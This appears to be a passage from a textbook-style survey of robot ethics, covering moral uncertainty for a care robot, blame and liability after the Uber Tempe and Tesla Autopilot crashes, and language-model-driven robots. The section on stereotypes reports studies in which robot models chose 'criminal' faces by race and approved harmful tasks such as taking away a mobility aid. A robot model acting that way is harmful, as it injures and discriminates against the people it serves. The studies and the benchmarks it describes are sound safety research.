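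### When one extreme theory takes over

A theory can dominate expected choiceworthiness even if it is given very little credence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. Doug is 99% sure that he should lie, but has a 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. One per cent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so to maximize expected choiceworthiness he must let the ten people die.

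The care robot has the same problem if its designers have any credence in the view that revealing a patient's refusal to anyone is infinitely wrong. Then neither N nor A would ever be permissible. If the designers also have a little credence in the view that allowing avoidable harm is infinitely wrong, every option is infinitely bad on some theory, and the method gives no answer.

MacAskill and colleagues respond that infinite values cause the same problem in ordinary decisions about risk, where nobody has a fully satisfactory solution either. They also suggest treating absolutist theories only as rankings, which would limit their influence in a Borda count. That would help Doug, but it means choosing a method partly because it gives the answer people wanted.

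An engineer would probably set a highest and a lowest score. This is sensible for a machine, but choosing the limits is then a moral decision. If the absolutist view about confidentiality has a credence of 0.01 and the credences of the other three views fall slightly to compensate, a score of −100 for N leaves the reminder ahead of respecting the refusal, at about 5.7 to 4.9, but a score of −200 puts the reminder behind.

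### Does moral doubt change what anyone ought to do?

The philosophers Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject the starting point of all these methods. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is right, not on the person's doubts about morality. So if the patient's refusal really is decisive, the designers ought to make the robot respect it, even if they were sincerely unsure.

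Weatherson supports this with a case about self-interest. Bob could visit an art gallery on his way home. He knows he won't enjoy the art, and he thinks there is a small chance that seeing beautiful things is good for him even if he doesn't enjoy them. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the visit would take time Bob could enjoy in other ways. If he had two equally long routes home and one passed beautiful buildings, they think he should take that one.

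They also use a case that requires no weighing. Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally, and she doubts that animal welfare matters but is not certain. The risotto is better if it does matter and no worse if it does not, so choosing the foie gras seems careless. A care robot could likewise knock before it enters a bedroom, even if its makers doubt that a machine can invade someone's privacy, because knocking inconveniences no one. This reasoning needs no precise credences or common unit, which makes it the least disputed use of moral uncertainty in robots. But it does not help with the heart patient, because each of her three options is worse than another on at least one view.

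Critics also object that good people care about others, not about doing whatever has the highest moral score. A nurse who consulted a table of credences before comforting someone would seem to lack that care. The objection does not easily apply to robots, which have no motives to criticise, but it could apply to designers who care more about the table than about the patients.

The most troublesome objection for designers is that the methods give different answers. Following the most likely theory gives R, expected choiceworthiness gives N, and the Borda count gives A. Anyone who is unsure which moral theory is right has at least as much reason to be unsure which method is right. They could assign credences to the methods, but they would then need another method to combine those credences, and so on without end.

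Even so, Weatherson and Harman's advice to use the correct theory doesn't help designers who don't know which theory is correct, and the robot has to do something when the patient refuses. MacAskill and colleagues answer that "ought" has two senses. Splitting the dose is wrong according to both theories that Susan takes seriously, yet a conscientious doctor in her position would do it. This is a good account of how to act responsibly with limited knowledge, but the patient may still have a complaint if the designers hedged when her refusal should have settled the matter.

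### Settling the matter in public

People who disagree about morality can also make decisions together without working out who is probably right. Himmelreich's argument that the people of a city should decide politically how cars behave also applies to care robots. A nurse who is certain that the designers' credences are wrong has no reason to accept their result, but she may accept a rule made by a legislature or a hospital committee that heard her objections.

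In the patient's case, the law already settles part of the question. Many countries give competent adults a legal right to refuse medicine, and they established it without assigning a probability to each theory of autonomy. A hospital in those countries therefore cannot score forced medication as just another option. Starting from the law also makes it easier to identify who can change the rule.

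Public decisions leave gaps, however. A law on consent is unlikely to specify how often a robot may remind someone, or whether it may tell a doctor about one missed dose. Majorities can also be wrong about morality, and people with dementia may have little say in rules that affect them every day. A committee could still use the methods in this debate as a check, by trying several sets of credences and looking closely at any case where a small change in them reverses what the robot does.

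### Asking a person

An unsure robot could also ask somebody. Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty* describes an agent that has a reason to investigate because it does not know which of several measures of value is correct. In the heart patient's case, learning for certain which of the three views was right would let the robot choose an option worth 10 points, compared with an expected 6.75 from the reminder, so the answer would be worth up to 3.25 points.

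A nurse can often remove the factual uncertainty, though she doesn't know which moral theory is right either. She may know that the patient took her pill at breakfast, or that the patient is too confused today to make the decision. Bringing in a nurse also gives the choice to someone with recognised authority, who can talk to the patient and be asked to explain herself afterwards.

But asking is itself a moral choice. Alerting a nurse is option A, which scores zero on the autonomy view because it overrides the patient's refusal. The robot could instead ask the patient whether it may call someone, though she may refuse that too. The designers also have to decide whom it should ask, since the nurse, the doctor and the daughter may give different answers.

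A robot sometimes has to act without asking anyone. A car about to hit a cyclist cannot wait for its passenger to reply, and a care robot may find at three in the morning that nobody is answering its call. Waiting is also a choice, and it carries risks for the patient. The robot's designers or the hospital will already have set what it does by default in such cases, whether or not they thought of this as a moral decision. They could ask each patient, while she is well, what she wants the robot to do if she refuses a dose and it cannot reach anybody.

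## Who has been blamed and made to pay after robot accidents, from 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving car that Uber was testing on public roads hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She was the first person to die in a crash with a self-driving test car. Uber's engineers had designed its cars to sound an alarm and slow down gradually if a collision was imminent and the permitted amount of braking could not prevent it, leaving the rest to the person in the driver's seat. Before the crash, the debate about responsibility had relied mostly on imagined machines, such as Matthias's galloping dog and Sparrow's bomber.

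### Six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead.

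| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; planned to steer round her |
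| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software tracked Herzberg the whole time but never correctly predicted her path. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

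Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but she got no alert when it began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not just to make the impact less severe.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled this system whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not give one system priority over the other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system working. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

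The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

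The NTSB also found that Uber had not done enough to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a machine that nearly always works to stop paying attention. Each test car had carried two people until autumn 2017, when Uber gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings. In less than a year, the recordings they did watch showed 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber had no safety division and no manager who worked only on safety.

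The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, which were Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, perhaps under the influence of drugs. The board does not assign blame, and American law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. "Probable cause" is a finding about what caused the crash, though it is easy to mistake for a verdict on who was to blame.

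### A settlement and a conviction

Uber settled with Herzberg's family 11 days after the crash. The family's lawyer did not disclose the terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*).

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, without giving reasons, and returned the case. Prosecutors then charged the operator with negligent homicide.

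The backup driver of the autonomous Uber pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports both sides' arguments at the hearing. The prosecutor said that her only job was to watch the road. The defence said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, and that such a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had sent her out alone.

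Uber's employee was convicted of a crime. Uber paid the family compensation in a settlement and was not prosecuted, so no court ruled on whether the company was culpable.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had limited control over what happened can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

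Elish's main examples are older than self-driving cars. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots' errors. But the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and the stall warning stopped at the steepest angles, then started again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

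Operators are not always blamed for accidents with machines. In the 1980s, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish expects a moral crumple zone when an accident attracts immediate publicity and the operator seems to have been able to prevent it. Both were true in Tempe. Television stations repeatedly showed footage of the operator's horrified face, and within days the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault.

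The operator received most of the blame, but it is less clear that her control was limited in the way Elish's definition requires. The Air France pilots were struggling with misleading alarms. The operator had a brake pedal and a clear view but was looking elsewhere, so she deserved some of the blame.

Elish points out that decades of research show people are bad at watching an automated system for hours and then suddenly taking over, and that Google changed its self-driving project because it doubted it could solve this problem. If Uber knew this, or should have, it had a duty to plan for operators who stopped paying attention. If so, the operator in Tempe deserved some blame, but it was a mistake to blame only her.

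*What's my role?* (2024), which maps who was responsible for what in the Tempe crash, also treats the operator as blameworthy for failing to watch the road and Uber as morally responsible for its poor safety culture. But it suggests that Uber's inadequate risk analysis may not have been voluntary, because the self-driving division feared for its survival and discouraged staff from raising safety concerns. That might excuse an engineer who kept quiet, but it is a poor excuse for the company, which created much of the pressure.

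*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) explains that blame often goes to the nearest person because observers first notice that person's failure to step in, and because an individual is often the easiest party to sue. The second reason does not fit Tempe, where the victim's family got its settlement from Uber. It may fit hospitals better, because a patient can more easily identify the doctor than the company that wrote the software.

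*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" more broadly, for any operator who absorbs responsibility for a larger system's failure, whether or not the operator could have helped to prevent it. This use is less helpful because it identifies who was blamed without showing that they were the wrong person to blame.

### How people divide blame between driver and car

Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and others (2020) tested whether people tend to blame the human. They described imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver who could override the main one, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each driver was to blame for the death and how far each had caused it.

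In some stories, only the backup driver made a mistake, swerving into the pedestrian as the main driver steered safely past her. In the first study, with 786 participants, the backup driver scored about 64 points higher than the main driver, and it made little difference whether the backup driver was human.

In other stories, as in Tempe, both drivers failed. The main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup driver did nothing. The human's blame score was about 17 points higher than the machine's. The presence of a human also reduced the blame on the machine. A machine that was the main driver received a blame score of 57 when its backup was human and 68 when its backup was another machine, though it had done the same thing in both cases.

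The gap varied widely in later studies. It was again about 17 points in the second, but 4 in the third, where the driver had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. It was 11 in the fourth and less than 3 in the fifth, which was the largest, with 2,000 participants. People in all five studies blamed the human more when both drivers failed, but the results do not show how much more blame a real backup driver should expect.

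Low expectations of machines do not seem to explain the difference, because participants in the preprint of *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent. Participants also assigned some blame to people riding in fully automated cars, who had no part in the driving.

Awad and Levine conclude that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers when driver and car are both at fault, and that governments should therefore set safety standards for such cars rather than leave this to the courts. But in 2022 Peng Liu and Yong Du reported that participants blamed the automation more than the human for comparable crashes. Jurors also know far more than people who read a paragraph online, because they may spend weeks hearing about a company's decisions.

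### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025 a jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019 a man was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. She died and he was seriously injured.

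The driver settled with the victims before the trial. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, noting that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it without paying attention. The jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports.

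According to CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers, the jury set total damages at $329 million. Tesla owed 33% of the $129 million in compensation, or about $42.6 million, and all of the $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* says Tesla had reportedly turned down a chance to settle for $60 million.

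Unlike compensation, punitive damages imply serious fault. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the judge told the jury that gross negligence is conduct so reckless that it shows conscious disregard for, or indifference to, people's lives and safety. Danaher thought this was one of the few kinds of fault that could justify retribution, and he expected robot makers would seldom be guilty of it. But the $200 million in punitive damages was about 0.02% of Tesla's estimated value of a trillion dollars, and no individual at the company had to pay it.

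The jury still assigned the driver twice as much blame as the company. This is consistent with Awad and Levine's finding but does not confirm it, since a driver searching the floor of his car at 62 mph may in fact have been more at fault. The verdict is evidence against the fear that juries will clear manufacturers whenever there is a careless driver to blame.

Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, partly because lawyers had mentioned its chief executive, Elon Musk, to the jury. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups urged the appeal court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it would require manufacturers to add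 safety features not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to reverse the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The appeal was still pending that summer.

### Three routes to compensation

Courts treat a robot as an object, so they look for a person or company to pay for the harm it does. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, note that when the law cannot trace harm to anybody, it treats the event as an "act of god" and the victim gets nothing. The law can trace harm to someone in several ways. Suppose a delivery robot knocks over an old man on the pavement and breaks his hip.

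To win a negligence claim, the man has to show that somebody owed him a duty of care, was careless and thereby caused his injury. He might succeed if the delivery company had received complaints that its robots failed to notice people with walking sticks and had kept them running anyway. This would be hard to prove, because the complaints would be in the company's files and he may not know they exist. If nobody could have foreseen the accident, he will probably lose.

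Product liability concerns the robot's condition rather than anyone's conduct, so the man has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect injured him. If a camera came loose because of a manufacturing fault, he need not prove that the maker was careless. His case is harder if every part worked as designed and the neural network mistook him for a shadow. As with Simpson and Müller's malaria drug, one mistake does not show that the product falls below a reasonable standard. American courts often ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether it was careless.

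Under the purest form of strict liability, whoever keeps or runs the robot pays because the robot caused the injury. Many legal systems treat the owners of dangerous animals this way, and German law treats the keepers of cars in much the same way. The man would only have to prove that the robot knocked him over. The company could insure itself and add the cost to the price of deliveries. However, this could make robots more expensive than human couriers even where the robots hurt fewer people, unless the couriers' employers have to pay on the same terms. Lawyers often call product liability strict too, since it does not require carelessness, but the victim must still prove a defect.

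In most American states, an employer's insurance compensates injured employees regardless of fault, and in return they usually cannot sue the employer. This gives them a reason to sue the robot's manufacturer. In 2025 a former technician at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, sued Tesla and the robot maker FANUC for $51 million. He alleges that in 2023 he was helping to take apart a robot when its arm suddenly swung and knocked him unconscious. The case probably depends on who should have secured the arm and cut the power, which factories had to decide long before robots could learn.

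### Should the robot pay?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they cause. It also suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots.

In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter objecting to the proposal to give robots legal personality. They said it overestimated what robots could do and was too influenced by science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of legal personality would suit a robot. If the law treated robots like human beings, they might acquire human rights, such as the right to be paid. If it treated them like companies, people would still have to make decisions for them.

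Alexander and colleagues distinguish human beings, whom the law recognises as persons because of what they are, from companies, which it makes persons because that is useful for arranging people's rights and debts. The Parliament's proposal treated robots more like companies, so the worry about human rights was probably exaggerated. The other objection is harder to answer. A robot has no money unless somebody gives it some. If the owner puts too little into the robot's account, the old man won't be fully compensated for his broken hip, and if the owner has to put in enough, insurance would do the same job.

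The Parliament changed its mind in a resolution of October 2020, which said that AI systems did not need legal personality because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Alexander and colleagues think the question will come up again if robots become so humanlike that people want to marry them or leave them money, though these reasons for changing a robot's status have little to do with paying for accidents.

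### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union updated its law on defective products in 2024. The new directive replaces rules from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that go on sale after that date, so the old rules will still cover robots already in use.

The new directive treats software as a product, including AI and updates that arrive after the sale. The main exception is free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that appear later if they come from software under its control. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

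The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The maker of Matthias's robot dog would then find it hard to avoid paying by saying that nobody had programmed it to gallop. But a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. Lawyers will presumably argue about whether unforeseen behaviour like this is an undiscoverable defect or a foreseeable result of letting a machine teach itself.

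The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. If the man with the broken hip presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also presume that the robot was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the man shows that his account is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

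A second proposal, the AI liability directive of 2022, would have given similar help to people claiming that someone was careless with an AI system. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. The man will therefore have new advantages against the company that made the robot, but if he thinks the restaurant that sent it out was careless, he must rely on national negligence rules, which vary by country.

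### Who counts as the driver in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised car drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself. If the car asks the user to take over and allows enough time, the user must respond.

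Under an earlier law, from 2018, if a self-driving car injures someone, the car's insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim does not have to wait while the two companies argue over who was at fault.

Much of this is not yet in operation. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

The immunity would not have covered the operator in Tempe, because a test car that needs a safety driver is not an authorised self-driving car, or the driver in Key Largo, because Autopilot requires constant supervision. The Act protects people who are no longer legally expected to watch the road, while Elish is mainly concerned with people who still are. They may be helped more by another part of the Act, which makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead drivers into thinking it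 can drive itself. The complaint about Autopilot in the Benavides case was similar.

### What a payment leaves unanswered

Compensation determines who bears the cost of an injury. It can pay for the old man's operation and replace his lost income, and he may care about little else. But Uber's settlement did not establish whether the company had wronged Herzberg, and because the terms are secret, the public doesn't know whether her family received an explanation.

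The rules that make compensation easiest to get may also make it less likely that anyone explains the accident. Under pure strict liability, the victim's lawyer does not need to find out why the robot caused the injury, and a company that prefers to keep its records private can pay at once. This is reasonable for minor injuries, but somebody other than the victim needs to investigate when a person dies or when the fault may recur in thousands of identical machines.

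### Recorders and the duty to report

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's test car recorded nearly everything its software did. In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that every robot should carry such a recorder, which they called an "ethical black box" after the flight recorders on aircraft. It would store what the robot sensed, what its software decided and what its motors did, with the time of each. If a care robot's owner was found on the floor with a broken arm, an investigator could check whether the robot had bumped into her or had arrived after she fell.

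A recorder can show that a neural network classified a woman as a bicycle, but may not show why. In a home, it also stores a detailed account of private life, and the robot's manufacturer would have an interest in deciding who may see it. These privacy and access problems are manageable if the recorder keeps only the last few minutes and an independent body controls access, though a short recording would miss mistakes that build up over days.

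Records are of little use if nobody knows an accident has happened. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars. Manufacturers of medical devices must also report deaths and injuries. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues counted 144 deaths in such reports on robotic surgery in the United States from 2000 to 2013, although a report does not establish that the robot caused the death. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk.

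There is generally no dedicated system for reporting accidents with delivery robots and household humanoids. Employers in many countries must report serious injuries at work, but the official form may not record which software the robot was running. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) cite several reports that workplace injuries increased after AI-controlled robots arrived, and call for mandatory testing and clearer liability. To tell whether the robots are more dangerous than the machines or people they replaced, researchers would also need to know how many robots there are and how many hours they work.

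Near misses are even harder to count. In November 2025 a former head of product safety at Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, sued the company for unfair dismissal. He alleged that he had warned managers that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and gashed a steel refrigerator door while an employee stood nearby. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The alleged refrigerator incident became public only because he sued, whereas airlines and air traffic controllers routinely report near misses to investigators.

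## How language models changed robots and the field's questions, from 2022

Uber's test car could only drive, so its engineers at least knew what task it would be doing when it failed. In 2022 researchers began connecting robots to large language models, and companies have since built robots that take orders in ordinary speech. These robots can receive orders that nobody at the company anticipated.

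### From an instruction to a movement

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, following an instruction to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and sets it down in the bin. The software that moves it is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and words into robot movements.

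The model works in a short loop. It receives the latest camera images, the instruction and usually the positions of the robot's own joints. It converts these into lists of numbers and relates them to each other, for instance by matching the words "watering can" to part of the image. It can often do this for objects it has never handled, because engineers trained it on pictures and text from the internet as well as on recordings of robots. Many of those recordings come from people steering robots by remote control. The model then outputs numbers for the next few movements, such as how far to move and turn each hand and whether to close it. Control software converts these into motor commands, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

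*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such systems, writes this as a function:

π: (o(t − k), …, o(t), g(t)) → a(t), …, a(t + H − 1)

o stands for what the robot senses, now and over the last k steps, g is the instruction, and a is a movement. H is the number of movements the model plans at once. If H is 50 and the robot makes 50 movements a second, it can act for a second before it looks again. That makes its motion smoother and saves computing time, but a child could step in front of it during that second. Engineers can reduce the danger by having the robot carry out only the first few of the 50 planned movements before planning again.

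Tidying a room takes hundreds of decisions, so Google splits the work between two models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planning model that talks to people, processes the video, divides the job into steps and passes each step to a vision-language-action model. General-purpose models not built for robots can now do some of this work too. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic, reports that OpenAI's Astra has beaten the best specialised models at handling objects.

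The same software can therefore make a robot fetch a drink, tie a knot or pack a box, and it can control different kinds of robot. According to Parada, a version that runs on the robot itself typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot.

This flexibility makes the robot's behavior hard to specify in advance. The Andersons could list every action and duty of their medicine robot, but nobody can list everything people might say to a household robot. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) begins with an order for a bath that is "nice and toasty". The robot has to turn that into a temperature, and water that suits a healthy adult may scald a frail person who cannot climb out.

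Matthias's robot dog was unpredictable because it kept learning after it was sold. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model may do something nobody predicted even if the model stopped learning before the robot left the factory, because the instruction or the room is new. Switching off learning, which would have solved the problem for Sony's dog, therefore doesn't solve it for these robots.

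### What robots could do by late 2026

Most working robots are still of the older kind. Rachman and colleagues estimate that there are around 5 million industrial robots, most of which repeat one job, such as spray-painting cars. Humanoids are far rarer, but their number is growing quickly. Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 in 2024, and one forecast put shipments for 2026 at about 82,000.

The newest general-purpose systems are mostly in trials. Google released its latest vision-language-action model on 10 November 2026, as Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The system picked and packed parts in a pilot at Mercedes-Benz with a 96% success rate, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

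*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* ranks robots on six levels, from L0, where a person controls every movement, to L5, where the robot can work anywhere. Robots run by vision-language-action models are at L3. They follow instructions through several steps, but somebody has to be available to intervene. At L4, a robot would finish long jobs and recover from routine failures with nobody on site. The survey found no evidence that any system had kept this up across a broad range of work; driverless taxis, for example, do only one job.

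The main obstacle is reliability. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time is a technical achievement, but if it makes 10,000 movements a day, about 100 will be mistakes. Rachman and colleagues note that this could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. Mistakes also accumulate within a job: if a job takes 50 movements and each has an independent 99% chance of success, the robot gets through all of them only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

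A robot that detects its mistakes can correct some of them, but detecting them is also difficult. In July 2026 Hansen and Xu reported that Google's planning model correctly identified which fifth of a task a robot had reached in 57.4% of cases. It correctly identified critical moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, 91.3% of the time. Its average error was 0.96 seconds, which is long enough to overfill a small cup.

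Araiza-Illan and colleagues show why detecting a failure can matter more than avoiding it. They compare two systems that tell a vehicle where it is. One works 99% of the time but never detects its failures, so the vehicle relies on false information 1% of the time. The other works only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its failures, so the vehicle relies on false information 0.1% of the time (1% of 10%). They add that the first system would be much easier to publish in a leading venue.

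Forecasts of household robots have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, now expects robots in daily life within 5 to 10 years. Unlike the earlier forecasts, Tan's has become more optimistic. Three years ago, Tan would have said "probably not in my lifetime".

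### Stereotypes and harmful tasks

In 2022 Andrew Hundt and colleagues published an early experiment on how the biases of a model trained on internet data affect a robot's actions. Their simulated robot arm used a model that had learned to match pictures with captions to choose between blocks showing photographs of faces. When the researchers told it to put "the criminal" in a box, it picked blocks showing Black men more often than blocks showing white men. When they asked for a doctor, it picked women less often than men. Nobody can tell from a face whether someone is a criminal or a doctor, so a well-designed robot would not have picked any of the blocks.

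Rumaisa Azeem, Hundt and colleagues later asked several language models to make decisions for robots. Some answers labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not European or able-bodied people. The models also approved harmful tasks, such as taking away someone's mobility aid.

Companies have since replaced these models, so the results do not show how a robot of 2026 would behave. They still matter because no designer had written a rule about criminals or doctors. The robot picked up the association from its training data, much as Delphi picked up the views of the people who supplied its examples. When a robot acts on such a prejudice, it can also injure someone. Perlo and colleagues imagine a peacekeeping robot that discriminates by skin colour and hurts an innocent passer-by, who, unlike a rejected loan applicant, cannot appeal against the decision.

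### Constitutions for robots

Some researchers responded by returning to written rules. Gips had thought moral rules were hard to program because applying them takes human judgment. A language model can check a planned action against a rule written in plain English. A list of such rules for a robot is called a constitution. People wrote the first constitutions by hand, and *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) points out that these writers could not foresee the many rare situations in which a robot might do harm.

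Pierre Sermanet and colleagues therefore had software write the rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), they collected situations from hospital injury reports and images of real places, and used AI to produce variations on them. The resulting test, the ASIMOV Benchmark, has 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They also used such data to generate constitutions. With the best constitution, a model's judgments matched the benchmark's answers 84.3% of the time, more often than with rules written by people or with no constitution.

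That still leaves disagreement in nearly one case in six. The figure also measures only judgments about described situations, not whether a robot would carry out a correct judgment without physical mistakes.

*SciFi-Benchmark* took its situations from science fiction instead. The researchers extracted decisions that robots and AI systems face in stories, asked people what they would want the machine to do, and tested the generated constitutions against those answers. Stories include situations that no hospital has recorded yet. But writers choose situations for drama, and a household robot is more likely to cause an ordinary accident, such as someone tripping on a toy it left on the stairs.

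Sermanet and colleagues value constitutions because people can read and change them, unlike the weights of a neural network. McDowell's objection to mechanically applied moral codes may also apply less to constitutions, because a language model may recognise an exception that nobody wrote down. But the robot's behaviour then depends on how the model interprets the rules, which people can't read in the constitution, so two robots with the same constitution and different models may act differently.

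A second benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, covers the physical limits of a particular robot. In one item, the model must point out which objects in a picture the robot may pick up, given that it must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg and cannot lift more than 20 kg. In other items, the model watches a video and has to find the last moment at which somebody could have prevented an injury. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a model puts that moment at 3.5 seconds into a clip that ends in an electric shock. According to *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, AI generated the images and videos from written accounts. Nobody had to get hurt for the test, but real accidents may be darker, messier and harder to anticipate.

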